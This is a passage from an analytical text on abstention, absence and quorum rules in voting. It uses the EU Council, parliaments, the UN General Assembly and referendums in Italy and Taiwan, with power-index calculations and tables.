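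The main reason is that the Council usually votes only after governments have negotiated broad agreement. Von Ondarza notes that public votes therefore never end in rejection. The 97 votes cover only proposals that were ready to pass, whereas the random model covers every combination of views that governments might hold.

Changing the probabilities alone would not make the model realistic. If states voted independently and each voted no about 1.15 percent of the time, 73 percent of votes would have no opponent, as in the actual record. But only about four of the 97 votes would have two or more states against, compared with fourteen in the record. If some states opposed more often than others and 73 percent of votes still had no opponent, the predicted number would be even lower. Opposition evidently clusters on certain proposals, which a model of independent votes leaves out.

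The record is also weak evidence of how governments use a veto. In a vote by qualified majority, a government can vote no to satisfy voters at home, knowing that the proposal will pass. Under unanimity, its no would block the proposal, so it would have to decide whether it wanted that outcome. The calculation is useful for comparing rules under the same assumptions about how governments vote, and it shows that treating abstention as a no would badly misrepresent the EU's unanimity rule.

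### Hungary's absence in December 2023

On 14 December 2023 the European Council agreed to open accession talks with Ukraine and Moldova. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed talks with Ukraine and could have vetoed the decision, but he left the room and the other 26 leaders agreed without him. Later that night he blocked a 50-billion-euro aid package for Ukraine that also required unanimity.

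Orbán could have let the accession decision pass by staying and abstaining. EU Monitor's *European Council decides by unanimity* confirms that abstentions do not block the leaders' decisions, and adds that no provision covers the case where many states abstain. Leaving distanced Orbán further from the decision than abstaining would have, but did not change the result.

The legal effect of an absence is less clear than that of an abstention. Under the treaty, abstentions by members who are present or represented do not prevent a unanimous decision, and the wording is the same for the European Council and the Council of ministers. The treaty does not specify what happens if a member is neither present nor represented. The leaders treated Orbán's absence as no obstacle, much as the Security Council does when a permanent member stays away.

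For a single member, absence and abstention thus had the same effect. They could differ if many members stayed away, because the European Council needs two thirds of its members present to hold a vote, according to EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority*. Ten absences would leave 17 members, one too few, whereas ten abstaining members would still count as present. A model can represent this difference only if it includes absence as a fourth option.

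### The Mercosur vote of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Council approved the signing of a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur by qualified majority. France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland voted no, and Belgium abstained. Romano (2026), in *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven*, reported that the 21 states in favour had 68.8 percent of the EU's population.

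Belgium's abstention had the same effect as a sixth no. Belgium has about 2.6 percent of the population, so its yes would have raised the total to roughly 71 percent, and the agreement would have passed whatever Belgium did. CAP Reform's *The looming Mercosur tragedy* had predicted that Belgium would abstain "for technical reasons". According to von Ondarza, Belgium often abstains because of government crises and quarrels within coalitions. Austria abstained most, twelve times in the 97 votes, which von Ondarza also attributes to coalition disputes. As in the Bundesrat, a government that abstains because it cannot agree on a position has the same effect on the result as one that votes no.

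RTÉ's *Writing was on the wall prior to EU-Mercosur vote* describes the majority as comfortable. This is true of the number of states, since 21 is six more than necessary, but the margin in population was only 3.8 percentage points. The agreement would have failed without the support of Italy, which has about 13 percent of the population and had earlier intended to vote no. Even Romania, with about 4.2 percent, could have defeated it by abstaining, without voting no. RTÉ mentions suggestions that France had lobbied Romania to vote no, but says they appeared unfounded.

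### Abstaining citizens and the square-root rule

Citizens can abstain too, and this matters for deciding how many votes each country should have in the Council. Suppose that each government votes as the majority of its citizens wish. A citizen then affects the EU's decision only if their vote decides the national majority and their country's vote decides the outcome in the Council. The citizen's influence is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

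In a country with n citizens, the first probability is inversely proportional to √n. For all EU citizens to have the same influence, each country's power in the Council must therefore be proportional to the square root of its population. In 2007 Poland proposed voting weights based on this principle, a scheme known as the Jagiellonian Compromise. Germany then had 82.3 million inhabitants and Malta about 400,000, a ratio of 206 to 1, so Germany's weight would have been about 14 times Malta's. The EU chose the double condition of states and population instead.

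The principle still holds in Kurth's model, where citizens can also stay at home. This option raises a citizen's chance of being decisive by the same 22 percent in large and small countries, so Germany's weight would still be 14 times Malta's.

This result requires turnout to be the same everywhere. If a share t of a country's n citizens stay at home, only about n(1 − t) vote, and the probability of being decisive is about √(2/(πn(1 − t))). Equal influence then requires weights proportional to the square root of the number of people who vote. If two countries have equal populations but turnouts of 80 and 40 percent, the first should have √2 (about 1.4) times the weight of the second. Defenders of an a priori measure can reply that turnout is behaviour and should not affect a constitution. That is a reasonable argument for using population, but it does not follow from the mathematics of abstention.

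Kurth's calculation also covers only the national votes, not abstentions by governments in the Council. The effect of those abstentions depends on the majority required.

### Enlargement studies without abstention

Recent research on EU enlargement still uses the binary game. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculate Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices for a Union with six more members from the Western Balkans, and for one that also includes Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. In the Union of 33, the largest states lose power and the smallest gain it, even though there are more members. In the Union of 36, every current member loses power, and Ukraine becomes the fifth most powerful state.

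Rounding probably explains part of the small states' gain. With 33 members, 55 percent is 18.15, so a proposal needs 19 states, or 57.6 percent of them. With 36 members it needs 20, which is 55.6 percent, the same share as 15 of 27 today. A higher share helps small states because it tightens the condition under which all states count equally.

These calculations can leave out abstention without misstating the rule, because they concern qualified majority, under which an abstention counts as a no. The binary game's two options can be read as "yes" and "anything else". Kovács and colleagues also leave out the requirement that a blocking minority include at least four states, which makes almost no difference. An earlier count they cite found only 19 groups of 24 states with less than 65 percent of the population, among some 134 million possible groups of yes voters.

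The omission matters more if abstentions make yes votes rarer. When states vote yes half the time, the chance of at least 15 yes votes is 35.1 percent. If a tenth of the votes are abstentions and the rest split equally between yes and no, the chance falls to 18.1 percent. If a third are abstentions, with the same equal split, it falls to 1.4 percent. The power to act cannot exceed these figures, since a proposal must also meet the population condition.

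Relative power can change too. With present populations and a yes rate of one half, the states voting yes hold at least 65 percent of the population about 18 percent of the time, so this condition is harder to meet than the one on the number of states. At a yes rate of one third, the chance falls to about 2.4 percent, and the number of states becomes the harder condition. Small states then gain power relative to large ones, because every state counts equally toward that number. In the Bundesrat, whose rule has only one threshold, the shares of power hardly change with the abstention rate.

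The binary game therefore works well for comparing states under qualified majority as long as abstentions are rare, as they are in the Council's public votes, but it is a poor guide to the absolute chance of passing a proposal. The indices also do not apply to decisions that require unanimity, including the decision to admit the new members.

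## Parliaments and assemblies, where abstaining differs from being absent

In a chamber of 100 members, 30 vote yes on a bill, 25 vote no, 10 abstain and 35 are absent. If the rules require a majority of the votes cast, the bill passes by 30 to 25. If they require a majority of the members present, it fails, because 30 is less than half of the 65 present. It also fails if they require a majority of all members, which is 51 votes.

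A ternary game has only one option for the 45 members who voted neither yes nor no. One option is enough if the rules refer to votes cast or to all members, because abstaining and being absent then have the same effect. It is not enough if the rules require a majority of the members present. If the ten abstainers had gone home, the 30 yes votes would have been a majority of the 55 members present. Viktor Orbán's absence in December 2023 had the same effect as an abstention, but in this chamber a bill that would fail if some members abstained can pass if they leave instead.

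### Four options without a single scale

Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, give each voter four options: vote yes, abstain, stay at home or vote no. A vote profile splits the voters into four groups, any of which may be empty, so n voters have 4ⁿ possible profiles. Three voters have 64, compared with 27 in a ternary game. A quaternary rule determines which profiles pass the proposal, and it must meet these conditions:

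- The proposal passes if everyone votes yes.
- It fails if nobody votes yes.
- If it passes, it still passes when some voters move from abstention to yes, from staying at home to yes, or from no to abstention.

So a move from no to yes can't hurt a proposal either. But the conditions do not rank being absent against abstaining or voting no, because real voting rules differ on both comparisons.

Laruelle, in *Dichotomous Collective Decision-Making*, illustrates the difference between abstaining and being absent with the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, which has 150 members. To pass, a bill needs more yes than no votes, and more than half of the members must be present.

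| | Yes | No | Absent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | 50 | 40 | 60 | passes |
| 20 opponents go home | 50 | 20 | 80 | fails, only 70 present |
| 20 absent members come and vote no | 50 | 60 | 40 | fails, more no than yes |

The bill fails if 20 members switch from voting no to being absent, and it also fails if 20 switch from being absent to voting no. So neither absence nor a no vote is always better for the bill. Josep Freixas and William Zwicker's 2003 model ranks a voter's options as levels of approval, so it cannot include the Belgian rule, no matter how many levels it has.

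Members who cannot abstain still have three options, since they can vote yes, vote no or stay away, but these options need not form the ordered scale of a ternary game. If their chamber requires a minimum attendance, it has the same difficulty as the Belgian one.

### Four kinds of majority

Laruelle and Valenciano distinguish four majorities for votes with four options, which differ in which members they count. In the table, Y, A, H and N are the numbers of members who vote yes, abstain, stay at home and vote no, and n is the total. The required share q is at least one half and less than one. The last column shows half the number of members counted in the opening example, which the 30 yes votes would have to exceed.

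| Majority | The proposal passes if | Options that work as a no | Half of those counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Y > q(Y + N) | none | 27.5 |
| Of members present | Y > q(Y + A + N) | abstaining | 32.5 |
| Of non-abstaining members | Y > q(Y + H + N) | staying at home | 45 |
| Absolute | Y > qn | abstaining, staying at home | 50 |

The Swedish parliament uses a simple majority. Spain's lower house needs an absolute majority for organic laws, which cover subjects such as fundamental rights, and the Danish parliament needs five sixths of all its members to delegate powers to international bodies. The Latvian parliament uses a majority of members present and requires a minimum attendance. Laruelle and Valenciano know of no parliament that uses a majority of non-abstaining members. They propose this rule, arguing that indifferent members abstain, so the majority should come from everybody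 else.

A proposal with an absolute majority also has a simple majority, a majority of members present and a majority of non-abstaining members. Either of the last two implies a simple majority, but neither implies the other. If 30 members vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 50 are absent, it has a majority of those present but not of the non-abstaining members, who include the absent. If the 50 attend and abstain instead, it has a majority of the non-abstaining members but not of those present.

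The kind of majority required also determines how a member can stay neutral. Under a simple majority, both abstaining and being absent are neutral. Under a majority of those present, only being absent is neutral, and under a majority of non-abstaining members, only abstaining is. An absolute majority leaves no neutral option.

These differences affect measured power even in a committee of three. Suppose each voter picks each of the four options with probability 1/4 and the required share is one half. For any one voter, the other two can vote in 16 ways, so the figures are easy to count by hand.

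| Majority | Power to act | Penrose measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22/64 | 10/16 |
| Of members present | 13/64 | 7/16 |
| Of non-abstaining members | 13/64 | 7/16 |
| Absolute | 10/64 | 6/16 |

The two middle rows agree only because the calculation treats abstention and absence as equally likely. That assumption is hard to defend, and it affects the first row too. For three voters under a simple majority, the Penrose measure was 5/9 in the ternary game and is 5/8 here, although the rule is the same. The increase comes entirely from assuming that all listed options are equally likely. Under that assumption, splitting the neutral option into abstention and absence raised the chance that a voter takes neither side from a third to a half, which made each vote cast more likely to matter.

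### Four kinds of quorum

Under a simple majority, one yes vote can pass a bill if nobody votes no. Many parliaments therefore add a quorum. Laruelle and Valenciano examine every requirement that yes votes, possibly added to other groups, exceed a share k of all members. Seven are possible, and they keep four:

| Quorum | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approval | Y > kn |
| Weak approval | Y + A > kn |
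| Participation | Y + A + N > kn |
| Rejection | Y + A + H > kn |

The rejection quorum requires the number of no votes to stay below (1 − k)n. For a given k, a proposal that meets the approval quorum meets all the others, and one that meets the weak approval quorum also meets the participation and rejection quorums.

Laruelle and Valenciano drop the requirement Y + H > kn because it would encourage supporters to stay at home. They also drop Y + N > kn and Y + H + N > kn because both requirements violate their conditions by letting an abstention hurt a proposal more than a no vote.

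Until 1890, the US Congress required the number of votes cast, yes plus no, to exceed a fixed fraction k of its n members (Y + N > kn). Suppose that a chamber of 100 requires at least 51 votes cast. If 45 members vote yes, 10 vote no and the rest stay silent, the bill passes. If the ten opponents had also stayed silent, only 45 votes would have been cast and the bill would have failed. Speaker Thomas Reed ended the practice by counting silent members as present. This turned the requirement into a participation quorum, which opponents could break only by leaving.

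Most of the parliamentary rules in Laruelle and Valenciano's list combine a majority with a participation quorum. The Belgian chamber and the Italian Chamber of Deputies use a simple majority with a quorum of half their members, while the quorum in the British House of Commons is only 40 of 650. The Latvian parliament can amend the constitution if two thirds of its 100 members are present and two thirds of those vote yes, so 45 votes can be enough. Greece has an approval quorum instead, so a bill needs a majority of the members present, and this majority must include at least a quarter of all members.

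The Turkish parliament has both kinds of quorum. A third of its members must be present, a majority of those present must vote yes, and the yes votes must exceed a quarter of all members. The parliament currently has 600 seats, so a bill needs at least 151 yes votes. That is a majority of those present if no more than 301 members attend, but if more attend, a majority requires more votes.

The list dates from 2010, and some entries need care. It places the Polish lower house under both simple majority and majority of members present. It also places the German Bundestag under majority of members present, although Germany's constitution requires a majority of the votes cast, which excludes abstentions. The Italian Senate is listed under the same rule, but it stopped counting abstentions as votes against in 2018.

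A participation quorum can give opponents a reason to stay away, and referendum campaigns have exploited this. Laruelle and Valenciano recommend the majority of non-abstaining members partly because it counts an absence as a no, so an opponent gains nothing by staying away. The rule also has a built-in quorum. If the required share is one half, a bill passes only when the yes votes outnumber the no votes and absences combined. Those two groups then make up less than half of the chamber, so more than half of the members must have voted yes or abstained.

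The built-in quorum ensures that enough members attend, but a bill could still pass with one yes vote and 99 abstentions. The rule also counts a member who is absent because of illness as an opponent. If 35 members of a chamber of 100 were absent, as in the opening example, a bill would need at least 36 more yes votes than no votes.

### When a member can decide the outcome only by leaving

The test for decisiveness in a ternary game compares a yes vote with a no vote, so it can miss decisive voters in a quaternary rule. Suppose that in the Belgian chamber 50 of the other 149 members vote yes, 25 vote no and 74 are absent. If the last member attends, 76 are present and the bill passes even if that member votes no, so the test does not count the member as decisive. But the member is decisive, because if they stay away, only 75 are present and the bill fails.

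When the votes of all others are fixed, a yes is always at least as good for the proposal as any other option. A voter is therefore decisive exactly if the proposal passes with their yes and fails with their no or with their absence. This can happen in five ways, each of which occurs under at least one of the rules above:

| Yes | Abstain | No | Stay at home | A rule that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
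| pass | pass | pass | fail | simple majority with participation quorum |
| pass | pass | fail | pass | simple majority |
| pass | pass | fail | fail | majority of non-abstaining members |
| pass | fail | fail | pass | majority of members present |
| pass | fail | fail | fail | absolute majority |

In a ternary game, counting single downward steps gives the Penrose measure. A quaternary rule may have no single sequence of steps to count, so one has to compare a yes vote with both a no vote and an absence.

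### Weights and dimension

A weighted quaternary rule gives each voter a number of points for each option and passes a proposal if the total exceeds a quota. All four majorities can be written this way. For example, Y > q(Y + A + N) is the same as (1 − q)Y − qA − qN > 0. Each yes adds 1 − q, each abstention or no subtracts q, an absence adds nothing, and the quota is zero.

The Belgian rule has no such form. In Laruelle's example, the original vote passed with 50 yes votes, 40 no votes and 60 absences. The two failing votes also had 50 yes votes each, but one had 20 no votes and 80 absences, and the other had 60 no votes and 40 absences. The counts in the passing vote are the averages of those in the failing votes. If weights existed, the passing vote's total would therefore be the average of two totals that do not exceed the quota, so it could not exceed the quota either. Giving members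 different weights would not help. The rule treats all members alike, so if different weights worked, giving every member the average weights would work too.

Points can always be compared, so when one set of weights applies to all voters, the options form a single scale, apart from any that are equivalent. A rule whose options do not form a scale therefore cannot be weighted, but having a scale is not enough. Suppose a chamber of 100 passes a bill when it gets more yes than no votes and at least 26 yes votes. A no is never better for the bill than an abstention or an absence, so the options form a scale. Votes of 27 to 24 and 26 to 24 pass, while votes of 28 to 28 and 25 to 20 fail. Each pair has 53 yes votes and 48 no votes in total, so no weights can separate the passing pair from the failing one.

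The same comparison gives a general test for whether weights exist. They exist exactly when there are no two equally long lists, one of passing profiles and one of failing profiles, in which every voter uses each option as often in one list as in the other. *Voting Power* used a binary version of this argument for the three couples. In any weighted game, if two winning groups exchange one member each, at least one of the resulting groups must still win. *A Three-Dimensional Voting System in Hong Kong* (2014) uses this other binary version to prove that the voting system of Hong Kong's legislature cannot be weighted.

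A rule that cannot be written as a single weighted rule can still be built by combining several. The Belgian rule, for example, combines a simple majority with a participation quorum, and each condition can be written with weights. The dimension of a rule is the smallest number of weighted rules needed to reproduce it, where a proposal must pass under all of them. Alan Taylor and William Zwicker introduced the concept for binary games, and Laruelle and Valenciano extended it to four options in *Quaternary dichotomous voting rules*.

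They proved that every quaternary rule is a combination of finitely many weighted rules. This can be shown by constructing, for each failing profile, a weighted rule that rejects it. In this rule, a voter contributes one point unless they choose the same option as in the failing profile or one that the conditions rank below it, and a proposal needs at least one point to pass. A profile gets no points only if no voter is more favourable than in the failing profile, so it must also fail under the original rule. The constructed rule therefore never rejects a proposal that the original rule passes, and combining the constructed rules for all failing profiles gives the original rule. This method uses far more weighted rules than necessary, but it shows that the dimension is always finite.

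Guemmegne and Pongou (2013), in *A Policy-Based Rationalization of Collective Rules*, interpret dimension as the number of separate tests a proposal must pass. Amendments to Canada's constitution, for example, need the approval of seven of the ten provinces, together containing at least half of the population. This rule has dimension two. The interpretation also fits the Belgian rule, which tests support and attendance.

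It fits the EU Council less well. Ley and Merkert (2026), in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, studied qualified majority voting as a binary game with 28 member states and population data from 2014. Earlier work had shown that the dimension was between 8 and 24. Ley and Merkert found eight weighted rules that together reproduce the Council's rule, so the dimension is exactly eight, the largest they know of for a major political institution's rule.

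Two weighted rules are enough to express the requirements on the number of states and on population. The other six come from the clause requiring at least four states to block a proposal. In the 2014 data, this clause changes the result for only ten of the 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible groups of yes voters, so a high dimension can come from a clause that hardly affects anybody's power. Dimension measures how complicated it is to describe a rule with weights, and a rule of dimension one can distribute power just as unequally as a rule of dimension eight.

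### "Present" votes in the election of a Speaker

In January 2023 the US House of Representatives needed fifteen ballots to elect Kevin McCarthy as Speaker. To win, a candidate needs a majority of the votes cast for a person by name. A member who answers "present" counts toward the quorum but not toward this total. The House had 434 members at the time because one seat was vacant. The table shows four of the ballots.

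| Ballot | For McCarthy | For other candidates | "Present" | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 203 | 231 | 0 | 218 |
| 4th | 201 | 232 | 1 | 217 |
| 14th | 216 | 216 | 2 | 217 |
| 15th | 216 | 212 | 6 | 215 |

McCarthy received 216 votes on both of the last two ballots. He won on the fifteenth because four Republicans who had voted for other candidates switched to "present", which lowered the number needed from 217 to 215. His 216 votes were two short of a majority of all 434 members.

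If a vote for any other candidate counts as a no, McCarthy's election is a pass-or-fail decision by simple majority. The fourteenth ballot was then a tie, and many members were decisive. Any of the 216 who voted for someone else could have elected him by switching to "present", and either of the two who answered "present" could have elected him by voting for him. On the fifteenth ballot he led by four votes, so no single member was decisive, because even a supporter switching to another candidate would have reduced his lead only to two.

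The six members who answered "present" on the fifteenth ballot could have left the chamber without changing the result, because a quorum would have remained. If the rule had required a majority of members present, their choice would have mattered, because McCarthy would have needed 218 votes with the six in the room and only 215 if they had left.

### Staying away in the UN General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority "of the members present and voting" for important questions and a simple majority of those members for others. Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, only members that vote yes or no are "present and voting", so a state that attends and abstains counts as not voting. A separate rule requires a majority of all members to be present for a decision. The Assembly therefore has the same kind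 of rule as the Belgian chamber, a majority of votes cast with a participation quorum.

In March 2014 the Assembly voted on a resolution that rejected the referendum held in Crimea before Russia annexed it. *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (Coggins and Morse, 2022) reports that 100 states voted yes, 11 voted no, 58 abstained and 24 did not vote. The resolution had a majority by any of the four definitions, but under a two-thirds requirement the outcome would have depended on the definition. The 100 yes votes were more than two thirds of the votes cast (74), but less than two thirds of the members recorded as present (113) or of all members (129).

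The 100 states in favour were enough to meet the quorum of 97, so absences among the other states could not have stopped the resolution. Abstaining and staying away therefore had the same effect on the outcome, but the two choices differed politically. Russia's hard lobbying against the text led some governments that sympathised with Ukraine to abstain or stay away. Israel's absence improved its relations with Russia and annoyed the United States.

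Coggins and Morse argue that many absences are strategic. The Assembly records an abstention as a position, whereas an absence leaves a government's view unclear, which helps a weak state caught between two powerful ones. A US State Department official told them that the permanent members of the Security Council quietly encourage absence as a way for small countries "to stay out of definitive voting columns".

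Coggins and Morse examined the Assembly's recorded votes from 1990 to 2014 to estimate how common strategic absence is. States missed about 10 percent of the votes. Coggins and Morse classify an absence as strategic if the state took part in another vote on the same day. By this definition, about 3 percent of all cases, or roughly three in ten absences, were strategic. In December 1995, for example, 22 states missed a vote on a resolution against nuclear testing but voted on other resolutions that day. France and China, which had recently tested weapons, had lobbied against the text. Fourteen of the 22 voted on both the resolution before it and the one after.

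That pattern is hard to explain by chance, but the 3 percent figure probably includes many ordinary absences. A small delegation may miss a vote because its only diplomat has another meeting. In 2003, 57 states missed a vote on a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency on a day when they cast other votes, and nearly all were small states with few resources. Coggins and Morse also find that ties to the United States and agreement with its positions affect how often a state is absent in this way. This supports the idea that politics plays a part, although it does not explain any particular absence.

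Other absences are involuntary. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state that owes at least two years of dues loses its vote unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. Coggins and Morse count 54 countries that faced such a ban between 1990 and 2014. Among states that missed more than half of a year's votes, nearly half of the absences coincided with such arrears. A model that gives every member four options would overstate the power of a banned state, which cannot use any of them.

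Corrections to the record also help distinguish mistakes from strategy. Since 1954, delegations have been able to tell the UN Secretariat after a vote how they had intended to vote. The minutes note the correction, but the result stands. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, examine 7,137 recorded votes from 1960 to September 2024 and report that the most common correction comes from a state that had not voted. They reason that a government that stayed away to avoid taking sides would be unlikely to declare a position later. Many of the corrected absences may therefore have been accidental, though a government could also have waited to see which side won.

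The Assembly considered this risk in the 1950s, when it discussed giving states that had missed a roll call a second chance to vote. Most members thought the change would invite abuse, since a delegation could miss the first call on purpose to find out whether its vote would be decisive.

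## Referendums with a turnout requirement

Many referendums, like many parliamentary votes, have a participation quorum. Suppose 100 citizens may vote, at least 50 must take part, and the proposal needs more yes than no votes. If 45 people vote yes and 6 vote no, turnout is 51 and the proposal passes. If two of the six opponents had stayed at home, turnout would have been 49 and the proposal would have failed.

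With 45 yes votes, the proposal fails if there are up to 4 no votes, passes if there are 5 to 44, and fails again if there are 45 or more. The fifth no vote therefore makes the proposal pass. Social choice theorists call it a no-show paradox when voters get a better result by staying away than by voting for what they want. Laruelle and Valenciano credit Paulo Côrte-Real and Paulo Pereira with showing, in 2004, that turnout requirements produce this paradox.

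An approval quorum does not have this effect. If at least 25 of the 100 citizens must vote yes, the 45 supporters meet the requirement whatever the opponents do. The proposal then fails only if at least 45 people vote no, so a no vote can never help it pass.

The effect is common in practice. From 1997, Oregon required a turnout of 50 percent for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, cite a count of 1,117 such measures, 141 of which failed only because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough additional people had voted no to bring turnout to 50 percent.

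A boycott can succeed with a smaller share of voters where turnout is normally low. Let v be the share of the electorate that normally votes, and let the quorum be half of the electorate. If all opponents stay at home, turnout falls below the quorum when they are more than 1 − 1/(2v) of the normal voters. With a normal turnout of 90 percent, opponents need to be about 44 percent of the voters, which is almost enough to win an ordinary vote. With a normal turnout of 60 percent, just over one in six is enough.

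### Italy in June 2025

Italian citizens can repeal a law by referendum. Article 75 of the constitution, quoted in International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*, requires that a majority of eligible voters take part and that a majority of the valid votes favour repeal.

On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italians voted on five proposals. Four, from the trade union confederation CGIL, concerned labour law. The fifth would have halved the ten years of residence that adults from outside the EU need before they can apply for citizenship. Istituto Cattaneo's *Referendum 2025* (2025), using Interior Ministry data, puts turnout at 30.6 percent of electors living in Italy, or 29.9 percent including those abroad. This was too low for any of the proposals to pass. On the reinstatement of unlawfully dismissed workers, about 89 percent of the votes were in favour, according to Italynews.online's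 *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum*.

Istituto Cattaneo also estimated how people in ten large cities who had voted in the 2024 European election behaved in the referendums. On the reinstatement question, at most 2 percent of the centre-left Democratic Party's voters stayed at home in nine of the ten cities. Among voters of Brothers of Italy, the largest party in the government, more than 80 percent stayed at home in eight of the ten. They had voted a year earlier, so they were not habitual abstainers. These figures are statistical estimates from polling-station results and do not show why people stayed at home. Some of these voters wanted to defeat the proposals by staying away, while others may not have cared.

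Italian parties learned how well a boycott works in 1999, when a proposal to change the electoral law narrowly missed the quorum although a very large majority of voters supported it. The register included many citizens living abroad, who did not vote in referendums, so a little deliberate abstention was enough to defeat the proposal. Italian referendums missed the quorum on two of ten occasions before 1999 and on seven of eight since. The exception was in 2011, when votes on nuclear power and water supply drew people from across the political spectrum.

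*Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) describes the 2005 referendum on stem cells and fertility treatment as the clearest example of a deliberate boycott. The Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain, and turnout was about 26 percent. About 88 percent of those who voted wanted to remove the limits on research.

### Taiwan in August 2025

On 23 August 2025, Taiwan voted on whether its third nuclear power plant should continue operating once the authorities had confirmed that it was safe. Under Taiwanese law, a proposal passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes and come from at least a quarter of all electors. The Central Election Commission recorded 4,341,432 yes votes and 1,511,693 no votes among 20,002,091 electors (*114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票結果表*, 2025). The proposal needed 5,000,523 yes votes and fell 659,091 short.

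The proposal would still have failed, and for the same reason, if all 1.5 million no voters had stayed at home. Under an approval quorum, opponents who expect the yes side to fall short have no need to vote, but staying away does not make the proposal more likely to fail.

Turnout in the two countries was almost identical.

| | Italy, reinstatement question | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 29.9% | 29.5% |
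| Yes votes as a share of valid votes | about 89% | 74.2% |
| Yes votes as a share of the electorate | at most 27% | 21.7% |
| Quorum | half of the electorate must vote | a quarter must vote yes |

Both proposals would have passed if there had been no quorum. Under the Taiwanese rule, the Italian proposal would have come close to the threshold and might have met it, depending on the number of blank and invalid ballots. But many Italian opponents would have had a reason to vote no under that rule, so it is impossible to tell from the actual votes whether the proposal would have passed.

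An approval quorum can also stop a proposal that most people support. In a poll cited in Dawn's *Taiwanese vote against restarting nuclear plant* (2025), 66.4 percent of respondents favoured restarting the plant if the authorities confirmed its safety. If this was true of the whole electorate, about 38 percent of the supporters needed to vote to meet the quorum, and only about 33 percent did. Li, Ho and Chen, in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, attribute the low turnout to fatigue from a major recall election held less than a month before.

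### When preferences do not determine votes

In a binary game, voters who want the proposal to pass vote yes, and those who want it to fail vote no. Votes therefore match preferences, and voters whose votes agree with the outcome get what they wanted. This no longer holds with a participation quorum. Supporters should still vote yes, but for opponents, as in the Belgian chamber, either voting no or staying away may be the better choice.

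Whether a voter can defeat a proposal by voting no or by staying at home can depend on what the others do. Suppose there are four voters, at least three must take part, and the proposal needs more yes than no votes. If two of the others vote yes and one votes no, the fourth voter can defeat the proposal by voting no, which produces a tie, but not by staying at home. If two vote yes and one stays at home, the fourth voter can defeat it only by staying at home, because a no vote would meet the turnout requirement and the proposal would pass by two votes to one.

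Measuring power under such a rule therefore requires an assumption about how voters behave as well as about what they prefer. Suppose that each of the four voters supports the proposal, opposes it or is indifferent, each with probability 1/3. Supporters vote yes and indifferent voters stay at home. The measured power then depends on whether opponents vote no or stay at home.

| | Opponents vote no | Opponents stay at home |
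|---|---|---|
| The proposal passes | 21/81 | 9/81 |
| A supporter gets the result he or she wants | 13/27 | 7/27 |
| An opponent gets the result he or she wants | 23/27 | 26/27 |
| The outcome depends on whether a voter supports or opposes the proposal | 9/27 | 6/27 |

The chance that the proposal passes falls from 26 to 11 percent if opponents boycott the vote, although the rule and the preferences are the same in both columns. Penrose's link between success and decisiveness still holds within each column if success means getting the preferred outcome. A voter who is not indifferent succeeds with probability 2/3 in the first column and 11/18 in the second. Doubling these probabilities and subtracting one gives 1/3 and 2/9, the values in the last row.

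The link no longer holds if success means that the outcome matches the vote. Freixas and Palacios count an abstainer as neither successful nor unsuccessful, so an opponent who defeats a proposal by staying at home would not count as successful.

Decisiveness has a similar problem. When opponents vote no, a voter who switches between yes and no changes the outcome in 9 of the 27 ways the other three can act. This number measures how much the voter's preference matters if everybody votes openly for or against. If the voter can also stay home, the number rises to 12, because in three more cases the proposal fails only if the voter is absent. That larger number measures what the rule allows a voter to do. In a referendum with a boycott, neither number applies, and the correct figure is 6.

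An opponent's best choice also depends on information and coordination. In the four-voter example, if the other opponents vote no, only a no vote defeats the proposal in three of the 27 cases, and only staying at home defeats it in another three. If the other opponents stay at home, a no vote is never the only way to defeat the proposal, but staying at home is in six cases. Each opponent therefore has a reason to join a boycott by the others. In the electorate of 100, by contrast, none of the six opponents could have defeated the proposal alone, because one absence would still have left 50 voters.

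### What quorums do to turnout

Maniquet and Morelli study large electorates in which nobody knows exactly how many people will be able to vote. They prove that, under a participation quorum, a boycott by all opponents is always an equilibrium, meaning no single opponent could do better by voting. This can produce two kinds of wrong result.

When a referendum has a turnout requirement, opponents can sometimes defeat a reform by abstaining, a tactic familiar from Italy. Suppose the quorum is 50 percent, and 45 percent of citizens support a reform, 30 percent oppose it and 25 percent are indifferent. If the opponents and the indifferent stay at home, turnout is at most 45 percent and the reform fails, although more people support it than oppose it.

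The other can occur only if the quorum is below half. Suppose the quorum is 40 percent, 42 percent support the reform and 48 percent oppose it. The opponents would win if they voted. But if they all stay at home, hoping to keep turnout below 40 percent, the supporters meet the quorum alone and the reform passes. Maniquet and Morelli find this most plausible when the supporters' share is only slightly above the quorum, and in such cases there is also an equilibrium in which the opponents all vote.

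Under an approval quorum, voting no can help an opponent of the reform but never hurt. Maniquet and Morelli conclude that an approval quorum is better than a turnout requirement even for a designer who cares about participation, not the number of supporters. They compare the two rules at the same threshold, so an approval quorum of 50 percent would still defeat the reform that 45 percent support. The approval quorum prevents the mistaken boycott in the 40 percent example, but it does not make reforms easier to pass.

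Herrera and Mattozzi reach different conclusions because they look at parties instead of individual voters. In their model, one party supports a reform and the other supports the status quo. People vote only if their party spends money on mobilising them, and neither party knows in advance how many supporters it has. In their numerical example, a party that spends x mobilises a share 1 − e⁻ˣ of its supporters, and victory is worth 4 to either party.

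| Quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

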